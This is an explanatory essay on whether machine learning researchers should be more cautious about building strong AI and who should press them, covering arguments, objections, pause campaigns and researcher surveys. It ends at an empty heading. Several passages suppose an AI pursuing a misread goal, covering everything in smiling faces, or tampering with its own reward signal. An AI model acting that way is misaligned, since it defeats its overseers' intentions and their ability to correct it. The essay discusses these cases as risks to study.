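# Should machine learning practitioners be more cautious about building towards strong AI, and who should press them to be?

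## What is being asked of machine learning practitioners, and who is asking?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people train programs on data instead of writing every rule by hand. Most of today's artificial intelligence comes from it, and several of the companies that practise it say they intend to build strong AI, which would match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. Since about 2010, researchers, nonprofit organisations and, more recently, politicians have argued over whether machine learning practitioners should be more cautious about where their work leads, and who should press them to be.

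Strong AI is also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. (Philosophers sometimes use "strong AI" to mean a machine with a conscious mind, but that sense hardly enters this dispute.) A practitioner is anyone who builds or studies machine learning systems, in a university or a company. An insider is anyone who builds AI systems or works where other people build them, and everyone else is an outsider. So a lawyer on OpenAI's staff is an insider, and a philosopher with twenty years of work on AI risk is an outsider. A frontier company is one that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

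### Why strong AI might be catastrophic

Part of the worry is that a system may pursue a goal nobody intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, gave a simplified example at a strategy meeting in October 2013, of which MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript. Suppose an AI makes people happy, and can do so only by making them smile. It does this well ten thousand times, then becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly and covers everything in smiling faces. This happens because its programmers misunderstood its goal, not because the machine broke, and the ten thousand good results could not have revealed their mistake. Yudkowsky added that such an error might last, because a system can correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but nothing in the world exposes a wrong goal in the same way.

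The worry gets much worse with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that each advance speeds the next. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in the 1960s, in a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A misjudged goal that is a nuisance in a weak system could then be impossible to correct by the time anyone noticed it. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. It also quotes a Center for AI Safety statement, endorsed by many senior researchers, that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

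Two people at the 2013 meeting were not convinced by the smiling-faces example. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, called the imagined system "extraordinarily dysfunctional". Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford and now the chief executive of Anthropic, found it strange that an AI with such a detailed model of what makes people smile would have so brittle a goal. That objection is stronger against the example than against the general worry. In a conversation a few months later, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, Steinhardt rejected several of the institute's premises but still thought the safety of autonomous systems was a really important problem.

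### Two questions that people run together

People disagree about whether practitioners should be more careful, and about whether insiders or outsiders should raise the matter with them. An answer to one question does not settle the other, and it is easy to find people who hold each of the four combinations of answers.

Steinhardt wanted practitioners to take more care, and wanted that care to grow inside the field, from research problems that other academics would recognise as their own. PauseAI, a protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in 2023, campaigns from outside the field for more care. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, was "not remotely worried" and gave many months of work on an AI algorithm as the reason, which implies that practitioners can judge the danger. Wei Dai (2012), in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, opens with Stuart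 Armstrong's caricature of the typical AI researcher, who finds the risk fascinating but treats it as somebody else's problem. This researcher is sure that his own research could never produce a superintelligence, carries on with it, and hopes the government will give the worriers more money.

Many of the bad arguments in this area treat evidence about the people involved as evidence about whether AI systems are dangerous. In 2015 several journalists responded to warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates by saying that none of the three was an AI researcher. Alexander pointed out that many eminent AI researchers shared the concern, but the response would have been weak even if none had, because a speaker's status doesn't settle whether the systems are dangerous. Critics of AI companies make the same mistake when they treat the profit motive as proof of danger. Showing that the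 companies stand to make a fortune gives a reason to distrust their assurances, but it doesn't show that they are building anything hazardous.

### From thinking about it to stopping

"More careful" covers requests of very different sizes. From mildest to strongest they run roughly as follows.

1. Think about the consequences. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, complained in the 2014 conversation with Steinhardt that researchers would tell him AI was 300 years away and then admit that they had never looked into the question. This request is only that they look.
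2. Adopt careful practices, meaning rules or habits that researchers take on to lower the risk of their own work without a law to make them. Ben Goertzel, who was building an AGI system himself, sketched a programme of this kind in an October 2010 essay on the site of the IEET, a technology think tank: build early-stage systems such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, study their ethics as well as their cognition, work out a theory from the results, and only then decide together whether to go on. Writing failure scenarios belongs here too. A failure scenario is a concrete, step-by-step account of how a present or soon-expected system could cause serious harm.
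3. Choose safer research topics. Steinhardt's candidates included turning vague wishes about a system's behaviour into a formal specification, more flexible ways of checking software against such a specification, and tools that let people see what a trained model is doing. A commenter under Dai's post raised the obvious difficulty, which is that nobody can easily tell in advance which topics will speed up AI.
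4. Stop at agreed warning signs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), would require each company to pass safety tests, and would have any company that fails them pause its frontier training until it passes.
5. Pace the whole field. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems improve, without necessarily stopping. Amodei asked for this in September 2026, so that work on preventing harm could keep up.
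6. Halt. A halt stops a whole line of development, either for a fixed period or until stated conditions hold. PauseAI wants one that lasts at least until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Stop AI, a group from Oakland, California, wants a ban on AGI outright.

A doctoral student could start on the first three now without asking anyone outside the department. Stopping at a warning sign requires a decision by a company's management, and pacing requires cooperation among most of the leading companies and probably several governments. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that it favoured a pause only if several well-resourced companies in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. Stronger requests therefore make less sense as appeals to an individual researcher's conscience, and they make the question of who should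 press whom more important.

Reporters do not always distinguish slowing AI development from pausing it. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models, and added that progress will still seem fast, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) described statements from the same weekend as a call for a pause. Readers who take Reuters' description literally will think the heads of these companies asked for much more than Amodei did.

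### Self-restraint or outside pressure

People who favour self-restraint start from the fact that practitioners know where their systems break and listen to one another. Steinhardt thought MIRI's trouble with academics was mostly cultural distance. To interest them, he would have started with the harm that badly engineered systems do and society's growing reliance on autonomous ones, and left out self-improving superintelligence. Researchers can care about software that fails without accepting an unusual picture of the future. An AGI researcher in the 2013 forum discussion *MIRI strategy* said that the people who might actually build a dangerous system were already paying attention, remained unconvinced, and wanted a technical argument before MIRI spent effort on a pamphlet for the public.

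But the best reason for this position is probably that even when a government orders a test, someone inside the company has to want to know the result. That would be true even if outsiders were perfectly persuasive. *Safety culture for AI is important* argues that where people do not care about safety, most safety measures turn into box-ticking, and companies dodge regulation or make it useless, as car makers did when they cheated on emissions tests.

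Those who favor outside campaigning reply that the field's incentives discourage researchers from wanting to know the answer. A commenter on Dai's post observed that the field rewards impressive demonstrations, so a researcher who avoids them ends up with a less prestigious job and fewer good students to influence. Steinhardt, who does not favor campaigning, suggested something similar when Muehlhauser asked him why so many AI scientists wrote as if safety would be straightforward. One of his guesses was that people do not want to think their own work could have bad social consequences. For companies the pressure is commercial. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the builders were coming to agree that a slowdown might be necessary, but that none of them could risk slowing down alone. An outsider has no model to ship or research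 career to protect, and so can ask for measures that would seriously set back an insider's work.

Outsiders have interests too. The person who opened the *MIRI strategy* discussion listed, as one advantage of alarming more people, that MIRI's funding would almost certainly rise.

How far apart the two positions are depends a good deal on how readily practitioners act once someone explains the problem. In the summary of the October 2013 meeting that MIRI (2014) published, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, held that it is relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety with useful action, while Yudkowsky held that it is hard. An organization can also change its approach over time, as MIRI did. In February 2011 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, told GiveWell (2011) that it was laying the groundwork for a project to build a safe AI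 itself. In 2013 Muehlhauser reported that a four-page pamphlet for the public had "accomplished nothing", and preferred to look for able technical people. By 2024 MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over its own research.

### The parties

- MIRI, the Singularity Institute until 2013, has argued for longer than almost anyone that strong AI could end the human race, and now works mainly on policy and public persuasion.
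- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that dates from 2014, makes grants and lobbies governments. When leaders at the United Nations called for pacing in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, gave the institute's response: such calls are welcome, but the situation needs practical solutions.
- Protest groups, chiefly PauseAI and Stop AI, demonstrate and campaign for a halt. Police have arrested members of Stop AI for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.
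- Frontier companies build the systems in question, compete hard with one another, and employ many of the people who worry most about the result.
- Academic researchers are divided. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, expects control and safety to become as central to AI as containment is to nuclear fusion research. Plenty of colleagues have seen no reason to change what they do.
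- Critics think the worry misplaced, for reasons that differ a lot. Andrew Ng, who built AI at Google and then Baidu, had little patience in 2015 with talk of machines wiping out humanity. Goertzel granted that AGI might do so, denied that anyone had shown it to be likely, and thought that holding back would cost lives that AGI could save. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in 2026 that Anthropic's proposal for a pause was neither genuine nor workable.

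### A short chronology

Goertzel's essay of October 2010 answered people who had told him that building AGI without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone. For the next few years the argument stayed mostly on internet forums and in small nonprofits, with Dai's post in 2012 and MIRI's strategy meetings in 2013 and 2014. In 2015 Alexander listed a dozen or so well-known researchers who took the risk seriously, but agreed with the sceptics that anyone demanding bans on AI research was an idiot. That consensus had ended by March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. PauseAI formed that May, and Stop AI followed in 2024. In September 2025 some 200 politicians and scientists asked governments to prohibit certain uses and behaviours of AI by international agreement. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026)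 reported that in July 2026 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing down. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours. By December the demand had reached the US Congress. On 23 November Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman who asked how many more of the companies' own engineers and scientists would have to give warning before legislators regulated the industry.

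## Why should a researcher be careful if their own work is unlikely to produce strong AI?

Most machine learning practitioners work on projects that will never produce strong AI. A doctoral student who trains a network to find tumours in scans, for example, will not create a superintelligence by accident. If the only danger were that a researcher's own experiment might get out of hand, nearly everyone in the field could leave caution to a few large companies.

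Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, wrote in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* that the word "risk" makes people think of physics catastrophes and asteroids. Researchers then conclude that their work is fine as long as it has little chance of destroying the Earth immediately. Dai thought that people need to learn how to give a superintelligence values like their own before somebody is able to build one, and that this looks very difficult. In his view, progress that brings that date forward without helping to solve the problem is bad because it leaves less time to solve it, even if each step is harmless in itself.

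### The argument step by step

Dai's post is short and leaves some of the steps implicit. Written out, they are roughly these.

1. If research continues, somebody will eventually build strong AI, and later systems well beyond it.
2. Making such systems safe is a separate and difficult problem, and general progress in AI does not solve it along the way.
3. If strong AI arrives before anyone has solved that problem, the result will probably be very bad and hard to reverse.
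4. So work that brings strong AI nearer and contributes nothing to safety uses up time that people need.
5. A lot of ordinary research does bring strong AI nearer, because it supplies methods, software, hardware and trained people that others build on.

A researcher whose work speeds up the field then has some reason to change that work, even if they have no prospect of building strong AI themselves. The reason is stronger the more the work speeds up the field. A large benefit to patients, for example, can easily outweigh a small speedup.

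Dai thought it was largely irrelevant whether an intelligence explosion is possible, or how certain it is that a badly designed superintelligence would destroy civilisation. To dismiss the problem, someone would have to argue that superintelligence is impossible, that the future will turn out nearly as well as it could if everyone simply pushes their own research forward, or that we don't much care about the far future. A commenter called this a false dilemma, because someone might expect people to raise their own intelligence long before they solve AI. The reply in the thread was that greatly enhanced humans wouldn't automatically keep human values either.

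Dai's list leaves out a better objection, that safety research may not get far until there are capable systems to study. Another commenter compared doing the research earlier to designing provably secure online banking before the internet existed. This objection challenges the claim that progress in AI does not help with safety, and later events partly support the objection. The blog post *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* listed early safety work that researchers could test on real systems, including a paper on training AI from human preferences, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns from their choices. Developers later used the same technique to turn language models into popular products. The technique served safety, but researchers could not try it on capable models until those models existed, and it also sped up the industry.

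Still, researchers could already work on much of the safety problem. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Stuart Russell described several open questions that people could work on with pencil and paper. One was how a machine might infer people's values from their behavior. Another was whether anybody could prove that a system physically able to tamper with its own reward signal would never do so. Russell also did not know whether values good enough for a household robot would stay good enough as systems became more intelligent. The commenter's objection is a reason to build some systems in order to study them, but not to build them as fast as possible.

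The last step, from one's own work to the field's progress, has a different weakness. Being careful gains nothing if a researcher has no idea whether a project will help or hurt. A commenter gave the example of someone who learns that a sneeze might, through a long chain of accidents, kill people months later. Trying not to sneeze would be pointless, because not sneezing is just as likely to kill someone. But researchers often do have some idea of what their work will lead to. Someone who finds a way to train general-purpose models at half the cost can be fairly sure that companies will use it to train stronger ones.

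Researchers can also badly underestimate what their work will lead to. In autumn 2012, a few months after Dai's post, three researchers from Toronto entered a neural network in a contest for labelling photographs. Any of them could have sincerely said that such a program would never become a superintelligence. But it won by a wide margin, and its success led much of the field to take up deep learning, the approach behind today's large models.

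When asked whether statistics, theoretical work, speech recognition or self-driving cars counted as AI progress, Dai admitted that there was no natural boundary and that the argument extended even to computer hardware, so anyone could reply, "Why are you picking on me?" He had turned down offers to co-author academic papers on his own decision theory and had argued against publishing them, and he hoped at most to slow AI down a little. The lack of a boundary is a serious problem for a field-wide rule, but it matters less to one person deciding what to work on next, who only has to compare a few projects.

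### Safety as part of building things

Another argument for care rests on what people owe to others when they build something that could hurt them, and it does not depend on deadlines. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in 2022 that the more serious the possible harm, the less evidence a builder should need before looking into it. He called this a lower burden of inquiry, and added that nobody should need less evidence to *believe* in the harm. For example, when a passenger reports an odd noise in a lift, the engineer should investigate, even though the report falls far short of showing that the cable is about to snap.

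Russell wants AI to work like civil engineering, which has no separate field of bridge safety because everyone who designs bridges learns how they fall down and worries about it. Some of his colleagues find the contrast between the two fields embarrassing. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a set of interviews with people who had signed that year's call for a six-month pause, quotes Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, as saying that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge "won't just build a bridge and let the public try it". Alan Winfield, a roboticist, asked readers to imagine "move fast and break things" as a motto for the railways.

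The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that calling attention to the risks of AI is inappropriate because advanced societies already have a culture of safety that will deal with any serious risk. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail and finding ways to prevent it, which means Pinker was relying on the activity he wanted people to stop.

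The comparison with bridges is imperfect. A civil engineer is responsible for a particular bridge, but a machine learning researcher often publishes a method that strangers use in ways the researcher never considered. Chemists may be a closer model, since their training covers how people can misuse what they make. Civil engineers also have well-tested theories of loads and materials. Nobody has comparable theories for strong AI, so researchers can't yet make safety part of the job by applying standard checks.

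However, the comparison covers harms that Dai's argument leaves out. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that researchers who justify AI safety by the prospect of civilisational collapse sideline bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. An engineer's ordinary duty of care covers all of these harms, and it applies even to people whose work will never speed up strong AI.

### Is it too early to worry?

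The best-known objection comes from Andrew Ng, who wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that worrying about evil superintelligence today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars when "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He argued that almost all the economic value of deep learning then came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and that the supply of labelled examples was limited. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he added that translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. He took this to mean that human-level AI needed significantly different ideas. He said an AI that turned evil might be hundreds or thousands of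 years off, and he did not know how to work productively on something so distant.

That last remark is the strongest part of Ng's case, because distance alone proves little. Russell wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence. When to start depends on how long the problem will take to solve compared with how long there is to solve it. Russell also thought Ng's Mars comparison was wrong, because nobody is working to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are spending enormous sums on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

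People also sometimes confuse two kinds of cautious estimate. Yudkowsky explained the difference in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected traffic will turn up, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy lorries. A researcher who says "probably not for a century" about strong AI sounds sober, but is using the accountant's kind of caution when safety calls for the engineer's, which would allow for strong AI arriving much sooner.

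In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed experts about when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67.5% of his 80 respondents said in more than 25 years and another 25% said never. Etzioni counted anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that experts saw no threat. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" himself and was annoyed that his answer was used this way. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Russell observed that, by the same reasoning, we would ignore climate change. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

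Later progress has greatly weakened this objection. Ng had said that everyone hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data and that nobody could predict when it would come. It came within a few years, with language models that learn mainly from huge amounts of unlabelled text and translate far better than the programs Ng had in mind. In 2020 Etzioni proposed warning signs, which he called canaries, that human-level AI was getting close. One was an AI holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic. To show how far off this was, he reported telling Amazon's Alexa that a trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and getting the answer "I don't know that one." Any leading chatbot can now understand the remark about the trophy and hold a substantive conversation. Etzioni had also written that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches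 and decide on limits, but by September 2026 the heads of the leading companies were asking for more time.

Ng may still have been reasonable to put his own effort elsewhere in 2015. But the objection was about timing, and it no longer offers researchers much reassurance. The mistake also supports Dai's argument, because people who expected decades or centuries of warning got about ten years.

### Someone else would do the work anyway

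A researcher can accept everything so far and still say that giving up a project would achieve nothing, because somebody else would take the job or publish the same result a few months later. This is the replaceability argument, and companies say much the same about their competitors. The argument is largely right that one person makes little difference. In a hypothetical case where 10,000 equally productive researchers are ten years from strong AI, if one leaves and replacements make up 90% of the loss, strong AI arrives about 53 minutes later.

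If speeding up the field by 53 minutes does negligible harm because the researcher is replaceable, then it also does negligible good. The cures that the researcher hopes to bring forward will arrive only 53 minutes sooner, and the case for staying has to rest on something else, such as interest or salary. Replaceability may make the stakes of a career choice small, but it doesn't settle whether faster progress is good or bad.

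A replaceable researcher can also leave with almost no effect on progress, an option that people who argue from replaceability tend to overlook. If safety research has fewer qualified people waiting to fill its jobs, moving there adds more than leaving takes away. The replaceability argument is weakest for the few researchers who have unusual ability or start a new line of work, because nobody else is ready to do the same thing. It also fails when many people act together, because replacements run out.

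### Who has to prove what?

Max More, a philosopher of the transhumanist movement, which hopes to overcome human limits through technology, proposed a "proactionary principle" as an alternative to the precautionary one. It places the burden of proof on "those who propose restrictive measures". In an online discussion of the principle, an engineer who managed a team writing software for safety-critical systems said what proof he would need. He wanted to see an AI, built on a design that researchers were actually using, go wrong in a simplified simulated world, along with good technical reasons to expect the same in larger systems, and he would ignore the subject until then. Someone else replied that no experiment could show where the burden of proof belongs, and that a meeting of transhumanists was always likely to produce a principle that suited them.

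These positions mostly don't conflict, because they set burdens of proof for different decisions. More's principle concerns restrictions on other people, while Bensinger's lower burden concerns whether to investigate a risk. A researcher can consistently accept both, investigating a risk on slight evidence while opposing any law against the research until the evidence is much stronger. More's principle applies to a compulsory halt, but not to Dai's argument when it is addressed to an individual, since a person who picks a different project restricts nobody.

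The engineer's demand was a good one, and researchers have since built many test environments of roughly the kind he described. But a weak system may be unable to fail in the ways that matter, so the most convincing demonstration might come from a system that is already dangerous.

### Delay costs lives

The same engineer also argued on moral grounds that if strong AI would conquer disease and natural death, every hour of delay kills the people who die in that hour. On this view, anyone who could speed up AI but works on its risks instead is responsible for those deaths. This is the most serious of the objections because the engineer accepts that technology can matter enormously and uses that as a reason against caution.

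As an illustration, suppose that strong AI would end all deaths, which is the best possible case for speed. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. Suppose also that strong AI would kill all 8 billion people now alive if it went wrong. Sixty million is 0.75% of 8 billion, so, counting only present people, each year of delay must cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. A year of extra safety work would meet that threshold if it cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it cut the risk only to 9.5%.

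The result moves a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Lives lost per year of delay | Cut in extinction risk needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths; only present people count | 60 million | 0.75 points |
| AI ends half of all deaths; only present people count | 30 million | 0.375 points |
| AI ends a tenth of all deaths; only present people count | 6 million | 0.075 points |
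| AI ends all deaths; 100 billion future people count too | 60 million | about 0.056 points |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the last kind of case much further in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). If humanity survives, it might settle a large part of the reachable universe and last for billions of years, so an enormous number of future lives is at stake. Extinction would lose all of those lives, whereas delay would lose only some. Bostrom estimated that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He acknowledged that speed matters far more to someone who cares only about people who already exist. The engineer had read the paper and was not persuaded, because he gave potential lives no value, which puts him on one of the first three rows.

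Even there, the starting level of risk matters. In the cases where AI kills everybody, people who die during the wait would have died anyway. If the risk starts at 20%, the reduction needed to break even therefore drops from 0.75 to about 0.6 percentage points per year of delay. A low starting risk weakens the case for delay because there is less risk to remove. At 5%, a delay of more than about seven years would lose more present lives than it saved, even if it made AI perfectly safe. Someone who thinks the risk is low, expects AI to end death and counts only living people can thus support a short delay but not an open-ended one.

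By the same calculation, about 6,000 lives are lost if a single researcher delays the field by 53 minutes, and cutting extinction risk by less than one in a million would save as many in expectation. Both figures shrink in proportion to the delay, so the question is still whether delay reduces the risk enough. Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce it, and researchers' estimates of the total risk differ widely. A year in which nobody does any safety work doesn't reduce the risk at all, and a delay could even raise the danger if it left the world exposed for longer to some other catastrophe that AI would have prevented.

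Haste can also delay the benefits of AI if it leads to a bad accident. Russell noted that from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Anyone who counts the lives that would be lost to slower development should also count the delay an AI accident would cause.

### Whose work does the argument apply to?

Dai's argument depends most on the claims that safety research lags behind and needs time, and that a given researcher's project speeds up the field. Doubts about when strong AI will arrive matter less, because solving the safety problem might take all the time available, however long that is. The argument would fail, whatever the date, if extra time didn't help safety research or if that research advanced automatically as systems improved.

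Nearly all of the argument for caution applies to someone who scales up large general-purpose models. Their job is to make those models more capable, so there is little doubt that their work brings strong AI closer. They also know a lot about how the models fail and may have some say in what the company does about it. The best reply available to them is that someone else would do the work, but that doesn't settle whether the work is worth doing.

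Dai's argument barely applies to someone who classifies medical images with established methods. The work adds almost nothing to general AI, and it helps patients who are alive now. This researcher's main duty is to take the kind of care a bridge engineer takes, such as checking whether the classifier still works on scans from another hospital's machine before doctors rely on it.

The difficult cases are in between, where a researcher with a narrow purpose invents a general method. In 2015 three researchers in Freiburg published U-Net, a neural network for marking out cells and other structures in biomedical images. Within a few years, leading programs for generating pictures from text were built around a version of it.

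## What do machine learning researchers think of the risk and of halting their field?

Most machine learning researchers surveyed take the risk seriously but do not want to halt their field. In an early 2025 survey, 70% of respondents opposed a halt to AGI research, although the typical respondent in other surveys gives AI about a 5% chance of causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines people who want a slightly slower pace with people who want a complete stop, so support for a halt could be much lower.

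### Whether to halt

The 70% comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) asked its community about 17 topics for a report on the future of the field, and 475 people replied. Two thirds worked mainly in universities, and about a fifth were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until such systems can be fully controlled. According to TechSpot, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned if private companies developed it. The support for public ownership suggests that most respondents don't think AGI is harmless.

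Full control is a demanding condition, so someone who voted against this halt might still support stopping until a system passed outside safety tests. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) described the majority as people who either did not support a halt or thought it unenforceable, and someone who thinks a halt unenforceable may still want one. The AGI result also probably rests on fewer than the full 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer on (only 31% took the questions on robots and other embodied AI, for example). AAAI's introduction gives the number of people who replied but not the number invited, so the response rate is unknown.

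In the same 2025 survey, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, a belief that can easily make a halt seem pointless. By July 2026, the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reported that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Anyone who opposed a halt in 2025 because they thought AGI was a long way off has reason to reconsider.

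Researchers were much more evenly split on whether to build AGI soon. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. About half of respondents wanted it soon, with 23% choosing as fast as possible and 28% choosing soon but not as fast as possible. Another 42% chose eventually but not soon, and 7% chose never.

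In the largest survey, in October 2023, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts collected replies from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports what rate of progress over the next five years would have made respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Five percent said much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. The question told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, yet only 35% chose slower progress, so fear of losing the lead to a rival cannot have been the main reason for resisting a slowdown in 2023.

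Researchers also seem to like safeguards much more than bans. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports researchers' average views on AI that has experiences of its own, using a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement. The average was −0.91 for a government ban on such systems and +0.79 for developers putting safeguards in place now. These results may not carry over to AGI in general, but they fit the AAAI answers.

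### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts ran similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time it told respondents to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one.

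| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median is the middle answer, so it does not show how worried the most worried researchers are. If five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50%, the median is 5% but the mean is just over 13%. In 2023 the mean chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 9%, and 38% of them gave it at least 10%. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is arguably better for somebody who has to act on the group's advice and cannot tell whose judgement is best, because it reflects how high the high answers are. The mean fell from 14% in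 2022, even though respondents in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at all tasks 13 years sooner than respondents in 2022 did.

Wording also affects the results. In 2023 AI Impacts gave random groups different questions about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The share who put the chance at 10% or more was 47% when the question was about AI advances in general, and 51% when it specified that people would be unable to control the systems. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the second share should be no higher than the first. The gap is small and may be partly chance, but naming a cause can also make an outcome easier to imagine. Wording made a much larger difference to forecasts of when AI will overtake people. Respondents gave even odds by 2047 when asked about all tasks and by 2116 when asked about all occupations,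 although the two questions are very nearly the same. If wording can shift their forecasts by about 70 years, respondents probably do not have precise estimates of extinction risk either, and an answer of "5%" may often mean that they think extinction is unlikely but wouldn't rule it out.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, raised a more basic objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, arguing that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The question with five outcomes is less open to this objection because it gives good outcomes as much room as bad ones, and the median there was still 5%. But it does mention extinction, and people may hesitate to assign zero probability to something a survey has just suggested.

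Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts and 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%.

A 2022 survey asked language researchers whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), 58% also found AGI concerning and 57% thought it was coming. The survey didn't ask for probabilities, and "plausible" has no fixed meaning, so someone who puts the chance at 1% might agree while someone who puts it at 5% might not. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group took part, about 5%.

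Low response rates are a problem for all of these surveys except perhaps AAAI's, whose rate can't be calculated. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to think so, the share in the whole field would be about a third. Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates, which makes it less likely that senior people or one region, for example, are badly under-represented. But they couldn't check whether worried researchers were more likely to reply, because nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were.

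The rise in support for safety research is harder to attribute to the survey's weaknesses, since the 2016 survey had similar ones. But supporting this research in a survey doesn't commit anyone to doing it. In 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem of AI doing exactly what people ask for instead of what they want very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. This is close to Armstrong's caricature of the researcher who finds the risk fascinating and leaves it to somebody else.

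### Why many researchers are unconcerned

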